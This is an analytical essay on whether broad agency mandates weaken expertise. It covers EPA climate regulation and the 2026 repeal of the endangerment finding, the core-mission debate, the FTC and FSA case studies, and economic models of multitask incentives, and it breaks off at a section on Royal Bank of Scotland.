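Climate change then raised the question of whether the Clean Air Act covered a new hazard. The Act requires the EPA to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in its judgement, contributes to air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) describes how the EPA refused in 2003 to apply this requirement to greenhouse gases. The agency argued that the Act dealt with local pollution and, relying on the tobacco case *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*, that Congress would not have delegated so large a decision without saying so.

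The Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The majority found the Act's definition of an air pollutant "sweeping" and "unambiguous". It distinguished the tobacco case because regulating emissions would not force the EPA to ban a product, and because the EPA had not identified any act of Congress that conflicted with such regulation. The majority also thought Congress had deliberately used broad wording so that the law would not become obsolete as science advanced. The EPA could still decline to regulate, but only for reasons related to whether the gases caused harm. The EPA concluded in December 2009 that six greenhouse gases endangered health and welfare, a decision known as the endangerment finding, and issued its first greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles in 2010.

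The ruling settled that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases, but later cases limited how. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Court ruled that a factory or power plant did not need certain permits merely because it emitted greenhouse gases. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 rule that the Court had suspended before it took effect. Earlier rules for power plants had usually assumed that a plant would run more cleanly, but this one based its limits on the assumption that the whole electricity industry would shift from coal to gas, and from both to wind and solar power.

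The Court ruled by six votes to three that the EPA could not do this, and a majority used the name "major questions doctrine" for the first time. Under the doctrine, judges first ask whether an agency is claiming a power of great economic and political importance, especially one it has found in an old or little-used provision. If so, the agency must show clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the statute. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that Congress often writes broad laws so that expert agencies can deal with problems it did not foresee. The 2007 majority had reasoned in much the same way.

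The EPA could still regulate carbon dioxide from power plants after this ruling, but it lost its most ambitious method. The decision made the agency's expertise a legal issue, though it did not remove any scientists. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that the EPA had told Congress, in a budget request, that it needed new kinds of expertise to analyse the electricity system. He took this as a sign that Congress had not meant the EPA to make such decisions. Like those who argue for a core mission, he treated an agency's existing skills as evidence of what its job is. That reasoning could become circular, since an agency has little reason to hire specialists for a task before it has the authority to do it.

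The doctrine is also easier to use against an agency that widens its mandate than against one that narrows it. An agency may have to show clear authorization to claim a new power, but usually not to give up one it has used for years. The EPA's leaders took advantage of this in 2026.

### Closing the research office

The EPA's scientists suffered a more direct loss in 2025, when the agency eliminated its Office of Research and Development, which had 1,540 positions and ten facilities. WOGX's *EPA’s research and development office eliminated; thousands laid off* describes the office as the agency's main science arm, designed to be insulated from politics. Its staff studied, among other things, how pollutants affect people and wildlife, and other parts of the EPA used the results to write rules.

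A plan to dissolve the EPA's research and development office and fire more than 1,000 of its scientists became public in March 2025, as reported in Eos' *Trump administration plans to fire more than 1000 EPA scientists*. The EPA announced the closure on July 18 and replaced the office with an Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions. The new office took in only part of the displaced staff, according to The Wildlife Society's *EPA shuts down key scientific office*. PBS's *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs* reports that the agency's total staff was to fall to 12,448, nearly 23% below its January level.

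The EPA presented the closure of its research arm as a gain for science. It said it had moved laboratory work and hundreds of technical experts into its air, water and chemical offices, where thousands of scientists already worked. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the cuts would help the agency deliver on its "core mission of protecting human health and the environment". Zoe Lofgren, the top Democrat on the House science committee, called the closure "a travesty", and another critic quoted in The Public's Radio's *Trump administration shuts down EPA's scientific research arm* predicted that the EPA would be "flying blind". The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, supported the EPA's review of its resources.

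It is reasonable to put scientists close to the people who write rules, because they are then more likely to work on questions that matter for a decision. But a scientist who works for a rule-writing office answers to managers who may want a particular result or need an answer by a deadline. Long-term studies are also easy to postpone when no single programme needs them, or when several need them only a little. The EPA gave up none of its subjects by closing the office, but it narrowed one of its functions, independent research. Moving some of the experts may have saved part of their knowledge, but it is unlikely to have made up for the loss of more than 3,700 employees across the agency.

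### The repeal of the endangerment finding

On February 12, 2026, the EPA repealed the endangerment finding for vehicles and all its greenhouse-gas standards for them. The agency explains on its *Final Rule* page that without the finding, it has no authority to set such standards under the part of the Clean Air Act that covers vehicle emissions. The finding had stood for 16 years, so this was a new reading of the law, and it removed vehicles' greenhouse-gas emissions from the agency's work.

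Kranz and colleagues divide the new reading into three arguments. First, the EPA now holds that the vehicle section covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. The section does not contain those words, but the EPA argues that without such a limit it might have to regulate even water vapour. Second, it says it must consider only emissions from new American vehicles, and that these are too small to matter. Third, it says it must consider cost and effectiveness when it decides whether there is a danger, instead of waiting until it writes the standards. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations* reports that, as a separate ground, the EPA cites *West Virginia* and argues that it lacks clear authorization to address global climate change.

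The first two arguments fit badly with *Massachusetts v. EPA*. In that case, the Court rejected the claim that the Act does not cover greenhouse gases, and described American vehicle emissions as a "meaningful contribution" to their concentration in the air. The major questions argument is probably a greater threat to the finding, because the doctrine has grown much stronger since 2007 and none of the five justices in that majority is still on the Court. But the Court once called the statute unambiguous, so it may still count as clear authorization. Kranz and colleagues add that the Court has limited particular methods of regulating greenhouse gases but has shown no interest in removing the finding.

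The EPA's 2025 repeal proposal disputed climate science, drawing on a report by five outside scientists whom the Department of Energy had engaged. A federal court later declared that the group had broken rules on open meetings and balanced membership, according to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The EPA dropped the scientific argument from the final rule, as JD Supra's *EPA Repeals Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Standards and the Underlying Endangerment Finding* notes. It kept the claim that regulating vehicles would be futile, and supported it with new modelling that the public could not comment on beforehand. The legal question may decide the case, but the EPA still needed technical work for part of its defence, and its opponents have attacked that part on both procedure and substance.

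Health and environmental groups sued on the day the rule was published, and Massachusetts, 24 other states and territories, the District of Columbia and 12 local governments followed in March (Climate Litigation Database, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*). The repeal took effect on April 20 (Chemnick, 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). In May a group of young people asked the federal appeals court in Washington to suspend it. Most of the other challengers have asked to delay the case because they want the EPA to reconsider its new modelling first. Menton (2026), a blogger who supports the repeal and accuses them of stalling, reports in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* that they made their latest request on July 29. The case was still pending on November 19 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

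In September the EPA also rolled back its 2024 carbon limits for many power plants, and health groups and states are challenging that decision separately. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the health and climate benefits the public loses from the two rollbacks will be worth over five times what the rollbacks save. That estimate depends on long-range models of electricity demand and car sales, and it is irrelevant to whether the EPA read the law correctly.

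If a court threw out the repeal because of a procedural mistake, the EPA could try again. If it upheld the repeal on the narrow ground that regulation would be futile, a later administration might dispute that with new evidence. But if the courts accept that the Act gives the EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, future administrations could not regulate them under the Act either, as the Harvard programme points out. Zeldin's changes would then be harder to reverse than Gorsuch's, because her successor could hire staff and restart enforcement, whereas Zeldin's would need a new law from Congress.

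### The core-mission argument

Zeldin's appeal to a core mission follows a long tradition. In his 2016 paper *Beyond Agency Core Mission*, the law professor Yoon-Ho Alex Lee set out the argument in full before criticising it.

James Q. Wilson observed that staff who share a sense of mission will do a task without special rewards. Their managers can set general goals and trust them to work out the details. Wilson also thought that people struggle to balance competing tasks sensibly.

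The next premise, which Lee borrows from the legal scholar Eric Biber, is that some tasks are complementary, meaning that effort on one makes another easier. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, could take on rules about shareholder ballots in 2010 because it already regulated other aspects of those ballots. The FDA would have done the job badly. Its staff would have had neither the knowledge nor much reason to care, and what they learned would not have helped them judge drugs. Lee calls the cost of motivating staff, building expertise and balancing goals inside one agency its *intra-agency coordination cost*, which a narrow mission keeps low.

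Supporters add that Congress can more easily hold a narrow agency to account, and that an agency with too many goals may achieve none of them. The management writer Peter Drucker cited the Tennessee Valley Authority of the 1930s as an example because it tried to please all its constituencies. As Lee notes, however, Drucker wanted agencies to set priorities and stick to them, and did not say that each should have only one task.

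If these premises are right, either Congress or the agency can act on them. Congress can give the agency only tasks that fit its core mission, or the agency can put that mission first and spend little on the other tasks Congress has given it. Some supporters also want agencies to avoid reading their powers broadly, but Lee mostly leaves this aside because courts can police it. He adds that where the law does allow the broad reading, people may disagree about what the core mission was. In the endangerment dispute, for example, both sides can say they want the EPA to protect the public from pollution.

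Lee accepts that an agency is more likely to succeed at a task within its core mission, but one of his objections is that the idea of a core mission has almost no basis in law. Statutes rarely name one, and a new duty from Congress counts as much as an old one. In practice, people identify the core mission by an agency's original purpose, and they apply even that test unevenly. Most count the SEC's supervision of investment advisers, which Congress added in 1940, as part of its core mission, but many exclude its enforcement of a later law against bribing foreign officials.

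His more practical objection is that when an agency neglects one of its duties, there is often no other body with the power to step in, whereas a competitor may serve customers that a company ignores. The Forest Service, which had long favored timber, was slow in the 1980s to collect information about the spotted owl and other wildlife in old forests. Biber thinks better information might have prevented the bitter conflict that followed between loggers and environmentalists. Lee makes a similar argument about bank regulators who neglected borrowers before the 2007 mortgage crisis. Biber agrees that every agency must set priorities, but whether a task fits an agency's culture is a poor guide to how urgent it is.

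Congress might avoid these gaps by giving every task to an agency that wants it. Lee replies that separate agencies then have to negotiate where their work overlaps, and may each pay for the same expertise. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission have had significant disputes over financial products, but by one account the EPA and the workplace safety agency have shared their overlapping work efficiently. Lee therefore suggests that Congress compare total costs. A broad agency makes sense if managing several missions inside it adds less cost than it saves by reducing negotiation and duplication between agencies. He admits that nobody can calculate these costs exactly.

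Congress can also make a broad agency work better by setting deadlines for neglected tasks or giving them to a unit with some independence. Wilson, the main authority for the core-mission argument, similarly recommended special protection for tasks outside the core, including a career path that lets talented people who do them reach senior posts.

Lee's framework is more useful than a simple preference for narrow agencies because it accounts for the work that nobody does. His examples are weaker as evidence because he chose well-known failures, which show that neglect can be harmful but not how often narrow agencies cause it. They also can't show that a different structure would have prevented the owl conflict or the mortgage crisis.

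Appealing to a core mission does little to resolve what the EPA should do. Lee describes the agency's goal as protecting the environment and public health, which is close to Zeldin's wording. Research on pollutants serves that goal directly, so someone could use the same core mission to defend the office that Zeldin closed. To justify closing it, Zeldin has to show that the new arrangement produces better science for the money. Lee also argues that if an agency has too little money for its duties, that is a reason to increase its budget, not evidence that its duties are too varied.

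### The Federal Trade Commission in 1980

Supporters of narrow remits also warn that an ambitious agency may provoke a backlash. Their best example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. In the late 1960s, critics accused it of wasting time on trivial cases. Congress responded in 1975 by confirming that the FTC could write consumer protection rules for whole industries, and the agency was soon working on many, on subjects from used cars to funerals.

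The FTC's most controversial proposal came in 1978, when its staff sought to ban television advertisements aimed at children too young to understand what advertising is for, and to restrict those for sugary food aimed at older children. The Washington Post accused the commission of trying to be a "national nanny". Businesses from many industries joined to lobby against the commission, and in the spring of 1980 Congress let the commission's funding lapse, which briefly closed it.

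The Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980 stopped the commission from basing the children's rule on the claim that the advertising was unfair. It also restricted FTC work on insurance and farm cooperatives and let Congress veto the commission's rules, although the Supreme Court struck down such vetoes in 1983. The FTC abandoned the children's rule in 1981. Its staff then shrank by roughly half over the decade under leaders who preferred individual cases to broad rules.

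Congress had given the FTC the power to write rules, so this was not mission creep as defined earlier. Its officials used that power against many industries at once under a vague legal standard. That made enemies faster than it won allies, the danger Wilson thought agency heads usually try to avoid. The commission still kept its main job of protecting consumers, and the fight led it to define an "unfair" practice more precisely, in terms of substantial injury to consumers. Congress wrote a version of that definition into law in 1994. The episode is fair evidence that an agency can lose powers by using them too widely, but the FTC would probably have lost some of its staff anyway because the mood in Washington had become more business-friendly.

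### The Food Standards Agency and horsemeat

Britain created the Food Standards Agency (FSA) in 2000, after the "mad cow" disease crisis had damaged trust in the agriculture ministry. The agency covered food safety, nutrition and labelling. In 2010 a new coalition government moved nutrition policy in England to the Department of Health. It also moved policy on labelling and on what food may contain to the environment department, Defra, except where safety was involved. The FSA kept food safety and still oversaw the local officials who checked whether food matched its label.

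In January 2013 Irish food inspectors announced that they had found horse DNA in beef burgers on sale in Irish and British supermarkets. Horsemeat is not usually dangerous to eat, so this was mainly a problem of fraud. Defra now set policy on such matters, while the FSA handled enforcement and any risk to health.

The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, reported on the affair in October 2013. It found that the division of responsibilities had confused local authorities and food businesses. The government had good arrangements for detecting unsafe food but weaker ones for detecting food sold as something it was not, and it had failed to spot the risk of horsemeat in beef products. In Lee's terms, the government had given the FSA a clearer mission but in doing so had raised coordination costs between agencies.

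The split explains only part of the failure. The FSA had last surveyed for horsemeat in 2003, when it still had its full remit, and local authorities had cut back on testing as their budgets fell. A single agency might also have missed the fraud, though it would have been clearer who was in charge. After an independent review by the food scientist Chris Elliott in 2014, the government set up a National Food Crime Unit inside the FSA but left labelling policy in England with Defra.

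## Why many tasks can weaken expertise: theory and statistics

Supporters of a core mission assume that officials do worse work when they have too many tasks. Economists have modeled when this should happen, and political scientists have looked for it in the performance of American agencies. The models are about effort rather than expertise, but the two are connected because an official who studies one subject in depth has less time for others.

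### Paying for what an employer can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over whether to pay schoolteachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters said teachers would work harder, while critics said they would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

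A simple version of their model shows why the critics could be right. A worker has two tasks and spends t₁ hours on one and t₂ on the other. The employer can't see the hours, only the results, and pays p₁ for each unit of result on the first task and p₂ on the second. Work is tiring, and its cost to the worker, C, depends only on the total hours. If an hour produces one unit of result on average, the worker chooses the hours that maximise

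p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂).

An extra hour is equally tiring on either task, so the worker will do both only if p₁ equals p₂. If the employer cannot measure the second task, p₂ is zero, and any positive p₁ draws all the worker's time to the first task. An employer who needs both tasks done should therefore set p₁ to zero as well and pay a fixed wage. Most people will do some work for a fixed wage, and this worker no longer has a reason to favour one task over the other.

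A similar problem arises when the employer can measure the second task only roughly. Paying for rough measurements makes the worker's income depend on luck, and a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. In the model, this compensation costs the employer ½r(p₁²σ₁² + p₂²σ₂²), where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the measurement errors. The employer therefore keeps the reward for the poorly measured task low, and has to keep the other reward low too, or the worker will abandon the poorly measured task.

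The employer can also divide the work between two people. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that one should do the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other should do the rest. *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) contrasts this with the approach of the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, who would separate tasks that conflict. The two approaches can give different advice when tasks conflict but are about equally easy to measure. For example, a town can count both its restaurant inspections and the diners its advertising brings in.

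Few civil servants earn bonuses for results. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, gives several reasons. Many public goals are hard to measure, and most agencies have no competitor to compare them with. Even when officials can measure two goals, nobody may have decided how much of one is worth giving up for the other. The EPA, for example, has to reduce pollution at a reasonable cost to industry, but what counts as reasonable depends on technology, unemployment and even the weather. Rewarding what is easy to measure can also do harm. A tax collector paid more for collecting more might treat taxpayers badly.

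### Why the Forest Service put timber first

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies the multitask model to whole agencies. Congress influences an agency by raising or cutting its budget, changing its jurisdiction, or calling its head to an unpleasant hearing, rather than by paying bonuses. Biber predicts that an agency will neglect a secondary goal if it is hard to measure and interferes with a goal that is easier to measure. A goal that helps with the agency's other work is safer, because the agency has its own reasons to pursue it.

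His main example is the Forest Service, which traditionally favored timber. The service could easily report how much timber it sold, but it had no equally simple figure for the condition of wildlife. Protecting an old forest for wildlife also meant selling less timber.

In Biber's explanation, rangers who cared about all their duties could still have drifted towards the one whose results they could show to Congress. This could have happened even if timber companies had not captured the service and its staff were not lazy. The problem is therefore harder to fix than capture, since replacing the staff with more public-spirited people would not remove it.

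An agency could try to solve the problem itself by finding better ways to measure the neglected goal. Biber thinks habit, professional training and the need to recruit staff who believe in the agency's main work often hinder this. Foresters who joined the service to produce timber had little reason to develop measures that would weaken the case for cutting it.

An agency with several subjects can also favor the ones that are easier to measure. Carrigan and Poole note that the US workplace safety agency has traditionally spent much more time on rules about accidents than on rules about disease, because accidents are easier to identify than long-term health risks. A separate agency for workplace disease would have found its results just as hard to measure, but it could not have turned to accidents instead.

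### Working for a reputation

Officials with fixed salaries may still work hard to win a promotion, a job in industry or the respect of other experts, all of which depend on how talented they seem. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, built the standard model of these career concerns, which he first presented in 1982. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, extended this work to officials with several tasks and concluded that having several missions weakens their incentives.

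A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that on each task

result = talent + effort + luck.

Nobody knows an official's talent, including the official. Observers, such as future employers, know roughly how much effort officials make in the job. They subtract the effect of that effort from the official's results and treat what is left as a rough sign of talent. An official who works harder than they expect therefore looks more talented. In equilibrium, observers predict effort correctly, so it doesn't make officials look more talented than they are. Officials still have to make that effort, because an official who did less would look less talented than he is.

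Let talent and luck each have a variance of 1, and let the same talent apply to every task, while luck varies independently. If there is one task, observers should give equal weight to what they believed beforehand and to the new result. If there are n tasks, they should give equal weight to their earlier belief and to each of the n results:

assessed talent = (earlier estimate + sum of the n results, less expected effort) ÷ (n + 1).

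One more unit of effort on any task therefore raises the official's assessed talent by 1/(n+1). If the official's disutility from total effort e is e²/2, and each unit of assessed talent is worth 1 to the official, then the official chooses e = 1/(n+1). The last column of the table assumes that the official divides this effort evenly among the tasks.

| Number of tasks | Return to a unit of effort | Total effort | Effort per task |
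|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Adding tasks has two opposite effects on an official's incentive to work. Observers see more results, so they rely more on the average result and less on their earlier belief, which strengthens the incentive. But extra effort on one of four tasks raises the average by only a quarter as much as it would if there were one task, and this weakens the incentive by more. An official with four tasks therefore works less in total and has to divide that effort among them. According to Dewatripont and colleagues, agencies with several missions therefore also receive less autonomy.

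The loss is smaller when luck has more effect on results. If luck has a variance of 9 instead of 1, the return to effort with n tasks is 1/(n+9). Going from one task to four then reduces it from 1/10 to 1/13, a fall of 23% instead of 60%. When outsiders can barely judge an agency's work, its staff have little reputational incentive even with a single task, so adding tasks weakens that incentive less.

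The kind of effort matters even more. The example assumes that effort on one task does not improve the others. If an official instead learns something that improves every result, such as statistics, the return with n tasks is n/(n+1), which rises from 1/2 with one task to 4/5 with four. A broad job can therefore encourage officials to build general skills while discouraging them from mastering any one subject. Whether that weakens an agency's expertise depends on which kind of knowledge its work requires.

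Career concerns can also make officials neglect a task that is hard to measure, even without bonuses. Suppose luck has a variance of 1/4 on one task and 1 on another. Observers should give the more precise result four times as much weight, so a unit of effort earns 2/3 on that task and 1/6 on the other. An official who can move effort freely will put all of it into the first task. Nikolova (2004), in *Career Concerns and Asymmetric Missions*, likewise found conditions under which officials concentrate on one of two tasks, and showed that more precise information can leave their employer worse off.

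### Missions that outsiders cannot identify

In the example above, observers know how officials divide their time. Tirole's 1993 paper, which draws on work with Dewatripont, considers the case where observers may not know this. In his model, a result depends on talent multiplied by effort, instead of the sum used in the example. An official who makes no effort then produces nothing, however talented, so observers can't learn anything about the official's talent from the result.

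Expectations about which task officials will focus on can be self-fulfilling. Suppose that superiors judge a defence official by whether weapons programmes get started and keep going. The official then has little reason to control costs. Because officials ignore costs, a programme's costs are a poor measure of the talent of the person running it, so superiors are right to ignore them too. Officials could just as easily concentrate on costs if everyone expected them to. Nothing ensures that they focus on the task that matters most to the public.

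Congress also cannot assume that officials will balance two tasks just because both are important. If one success is enough to prove that an official is talented, officials are safer putting all their effort into one task than risking two mediocre results. They have a reason to work on both only if observers are mainly impressed by success in both.

A *fuzzy mission* is one that outsiders cannot identify. Half the officials may be pursuing one goal and half another, so a poor result could mean either a lack of talent or a choice to work on something else. Tirole compares this to a student who passes Latin and fails mathematics. The student probably concentrated on Latin, but an employer can't be sure. Since observers do not know which goal an official pursued, they give less credit for success and less blame for failure. In the cases that Tirole and Dewatripont worked out, officials with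 a fuzzy mission made less effort than officials with a clear single mission, even though both concentrated on one task.

This differs from priority goal ambiguity, in which the staff themselves must work out which goal comes first. An agency can have one problem without the other. If its published mission is out of date, for instance, its staff may know exactly what they are doing while Congress does not.

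Professions can make an agency's mission clearer, as can laws and forceful leaders. Tirole observes that lawyers at the Federal Trade Commission emphasise the legal side of a case, which law firms will notice, while its economists emphasise the economics, which universities and consulting firms will notice. Dewatripont and colleagues find that professionalisation gives an agency a sense of mission and that specialisation strengthens officials' incentives. A technical agency may therefore keep its specialists motivated despite a broad remit if other experts can see and judge their work.

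### Tirole on socially responsible agencies

Thirty years after that paper, Tirole (2023) used the same ideas in *Socially Responsible Agencies* to argue against a popular reform. He considers whether competition authorities should also pursue goals such as protecting the environment and reducing inequality, and whether central banks should take on climate change. He sums up the career-concerns result as "grasp all, lose all", and although he thinks the goals are worthy, he warns against giving them to agencies set up to do something else.

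He also warns of "mission substitution". If an agency gets a new task but no new money, it has to take staff from its old work. It may take too many if the politicians who influence its leaders' careers care most about the new task. Carrigan and Poole describe a case in which the government may have wanted this shift. They cite research arguing that President George W. Bush gave new security duties to the agencies he moved into the Department of Homeland Security without increasing their budgets, leaving them less to spend on their older programmes.

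Several of Tirole's objections concern the government as a whole. If many agencies are responsible for climate policy, voters may not know which to blame for its failure, and companies have to guess what each will demand. Elected politicians also get an excuse for doing nothing. Governments give some agencies independence because those agencies have limited powers and clear goals, so an agency that takes on political questions may lose it.

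One of Tirole's examples suggests a partial solution. The Dutch competition authority had to judge an agreement to close coal-burning power stations. It estimated that the closures would cost electricity customers €75 million a year. Total emissions would not have fallen, because of the European cap, but even if they had, the authority valued the benefit at only €30 million. It ruled against the agreement. The authority could compare the two goals because it had put a price on carbon, and Tirole says that agencies asked to make such judgements need to be given a carbon price. Legislators can make a broad mandate less ambiguous by setting such values, but only for goals whose value they are willing to state.

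Tirole concedes that a narrow mandate can fail when something unexpected happens, and that a central bank may be right to go beyond its usual role in a crisis if politicians are deadlocked. He does not think this justifies permanent work by central banks on climate change or inequality, because governments have known about both for years. He argues from theory and examples, and does not measure how often broader mandates have caused the harms he describes.

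### Programme ratings and staff surveys

The public administration scholars Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey were among the first to try to test such ideas across many agencies. In 2005 they published measures of several kinds of goal ambiguity for 115 US federal agencies. They based their measure of priority goal ambiguity on the number of long-term goals and annual targets in each agency's plans, reasoning that staff with a longer list have more room to choose among them. In a second paper that year, they compared ambiguity with federal employees' answers to a 2000 survey on subjects such as the quality of work and management. Agencies with more ambiguous goals tended to perform worse.

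A count of goals is easy to repeat but crude, because an agency that ranks its ten goals may have clearer priorities than one that leaves two unranked. Employees' opinions of their agency are also a weak measure of its performance, since people who are confused about their priorities may be unhappy with other things too.

Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar at George Washington University, used the programme ratings that budget examiners produced under President George W. Bush. They rated about 1,000 programmes between 2002 and 2008, and results made up half of each score. In work that Carrigan and Poole summarise, he looked at whether programmes achieved their goals and compared three groups of agencies:

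- agencies that combine regulation with other work, such as the Fish and Wildlife Service, the Bureau of Land Management and the Internal Revenue Service
- agencies that mainly regulate, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission
- agencies with no important regulatory role, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The agencies that combined regulation with other work scored lower on average than either of the other groups. This makes it less likely that they scored badly only because regulation is hard to do or to rate, since the agencies that mainly regulate would then have scored just as badly. In federal staff surveys, employees of the agencies with combined roles were also less clear about how their jobs related to their agency's goals, which helped explain the lower ratings.

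Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that agencies with more programmes performed worse. This was largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or companies, as the Bureau of Land Management does with oil companies. Staff in such agencies were less certain of their priorities, which partly explained the poor performance.

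These results are mostly about functional breadth. An agency that regulates air pollution and then takes on water pollution has added a subject, but its role is still to restrain polluters. Carrigan's count of programmes includes some breadth of subject, but the damage came largely from conflicting roles. His findings therefore give little reason to expect the same harm when an agency adds a subject without adding a conflict. They are a better argument against making a regulator promote an industry than against letting it regulate a second one.

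The studies also can't show that breadth caused the poor performance. Congress does not assign tasks at random, and it may give an agency several because the problem is difficult. Other factors also affect the ratings. Carrigan and Poole report, for example, that agencies led by political appointees scored lower than those led by career officials.

The ratings also do not measure expertise directly. The staff surveys show whether employees understand how their work fits the agency's goals, but not whether they know their subject. Better evidence would come from tracking what happened to an agency's specialists, and to the quality of their work, before and after its remit changed.

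### What a combined agency gains

Carrigan (2017) argues in *Structured to Fail?* that combining regulation with other work is sometimes still better than separating them, even though combined agencies receive lower ratings. The ratings cover only agencies that exist, so they do not show how a combined agency's parts would have performed if Congress had divided it. The separate parts might have done even worse.

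*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) presents a formal model of an agency whose several roles create ambiguity about its goals. Splitting the agency makes each resulting agency's goal clearer, but it also makes coordination harder, which matters if the tasks depend on each other. In the model, coordination matters more in the same cases where ambiguity does the most damage, so evidence that staff are badly confused is not enough to justify a split.

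Separated agencies can fail to share information or coordinate their work. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 saw a basic need to give the agencies that protect American borders stronger incentives to share intelligence. The US government created the Minerals Management Service partly because poor coordination between two older agencies was costing it hundreds of millions of dollars a year in oil and gas revenue.

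Some duplication between agencies is useful, though, because one may catch what the other misses, and competition may improve both. Carrigan and Poole suggest that separate agencies can keep some of this benefit by writing rules together or signing agreements about who does what. These arrangements also take staff time.

### Keeping several tasks in order

The career-concerns example is about the number of tasks one official has, not the number a whole agency has. An agency that covers ten subjects can assign each specialist to only one. Its leaders still have to balance all ten, but most of the staff do not, so an agency can gain from separating tasks without splitting up.

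Agencies usually separate tasks by putting each in its own division with its own managers. Distance can have a similar effect, as can hiring people with different training or letting divisions use separate computer systems. But the agency may then lose the shared information that was the reason for combining the tasks, and staff can come to resent each other. Carrigan and Poole cite a study of the US State Department in which employees with different professional norms came into conflict after a reorganisation, partly because the department used different systems to evaluate them.

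Leaders can instead decide which goal comes first. During the American savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s and early 1990s, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation concentrated on keeping its bank insurance fund solvent, and Carrigan and Poole attribute much of its effective response to this focus. But when an agency ranks its goals, the lower-ranked work suffers. Carrigan and Poole write that the FDA prioritized approving new drugs and paid less attention to those already on the market. This helped the FDA's reputation, but it meant that much of the response to drugs that later proved unsafe came through lawsuits.

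Ranking goals works best when the top goal is also the most important one. Managers may instead put first the goal that is easiest to achieve or report, or set simple targets that staff can meet without serving the agency's purpose. The agency then looks more focused but does less good. Carrigan and Poole call this *goal displacement*, and it is especially likely when promotions depend on the targets.

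Congress can also ask another agency to protect the neglected goal. In the weaker arrangements Biber describes, the other agency only comments on decisions, which takes few resources but is easy to ignore. In the stronger ones, it can block them. Under the Endangered Species Act, for example, a federal agency whose plans might harm a protected species must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service, and private groups can sue to enforce the law. The White House budget office has similar power over many new regulations, with the president's backing. Biber expects the stronger arrangements to protect neglected goals better, but they take up more of the president's time or lead to more lawsuits, whose cost can outweigh the benefits of the review.

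## Financial supervisors: one authority, two authorities and the return to financial risk

Financial regulation is a rare test of whether a narrower mandate makes an agency more expert. Britain merged its financial regulators into one authority, then divided the work between two new bodies after that authority missed serious weaknesses in two large banks. In the United States, critics partly blamed a 2023 bank failure on supervisors' interest in climate change.

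Supervisors of financial firms do two main kinds of work. In *prudential supervision*, they assess whether a firm might fail by checking its capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses), its liquidity (the cash and easily sold assets it can use to repay people who want their money back) and the quality of its loans. In *conduct supervision*, they assess whether the firm treats its customers fairly, for example by explaining the risks of an investment before selling it. The two can conflict when a bank has cheated its customers and owes them so much compensation that paying it would weaken the bank. Carrigan and Poole mention that combining oversight of financial risk with protection of borrowers can force a regulator to make trade-offs.

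### Nine regulators become one

In May 1997 Gordon Brown, Britain's new finance minister, announced that a single body would take over the work of nine regulators. Financial companies increasingly combined banking, insurance and investment, so a regulator that covered one industry oversaw only part of a company. The Bank of England lost its job of supervising banks, which it had done with mixed results. The fraud-ridden bank BCCI had collapsed in 1991, and one trader had bankrupted Barings in 1995. The new Financial Services Authority (FSA) took over bank supervision in 1998 and gained its full legal powers in December 2001.

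Parliament gave the FSA four unranked objectives: to maintain confidence in the financial system, promote public understanding of it, protect consumers and reduce financial crime. The FSA also had to "have regard" to the competitiveness of British finance, which meant considering it without having to pursue it as a goal. Financial stability became a separate objective only in 2010.

### Northern Rock

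Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that got most of its money from financial markets rather than from savers. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not replace the loans it had to repay. The Bank of England stepped in to lend to it in September, and depositors queued outside Northern Rock's branches to withdraw their savings.

Eighteen months earlier, an FSA panel had decided that Northern Rock needed only the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between its major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The panel had no serious financial analysis of the bank because the FSA did not require supervisors to provide any. The FSA's internal auditors thought such analysis might have drawn attention to the bank's ambitious growth targets, narrow margins and reliance on markets. In the two and a half years before the crisis,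 supervisors held only eight regular monitoring meetings with the bank, and responsibility for it passed between three departments. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) called the audit's findings a catalogue of basic errors.

Weak management explains most of this better than the breadth of the FSA's remit does. An agency that supervised only banks could also have passed a bank between three departments. The missing analysis was a different problem, because supervisors were following the FSA's normal practice. The FSA's board still focused on how staff had carried out the approach. In March 2008 it backed a programme to improve supervision but confirmed its support for relying on broad principles and on firms' own boards, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves To Enhance Supervision*.

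### Royal Bank of Scotland

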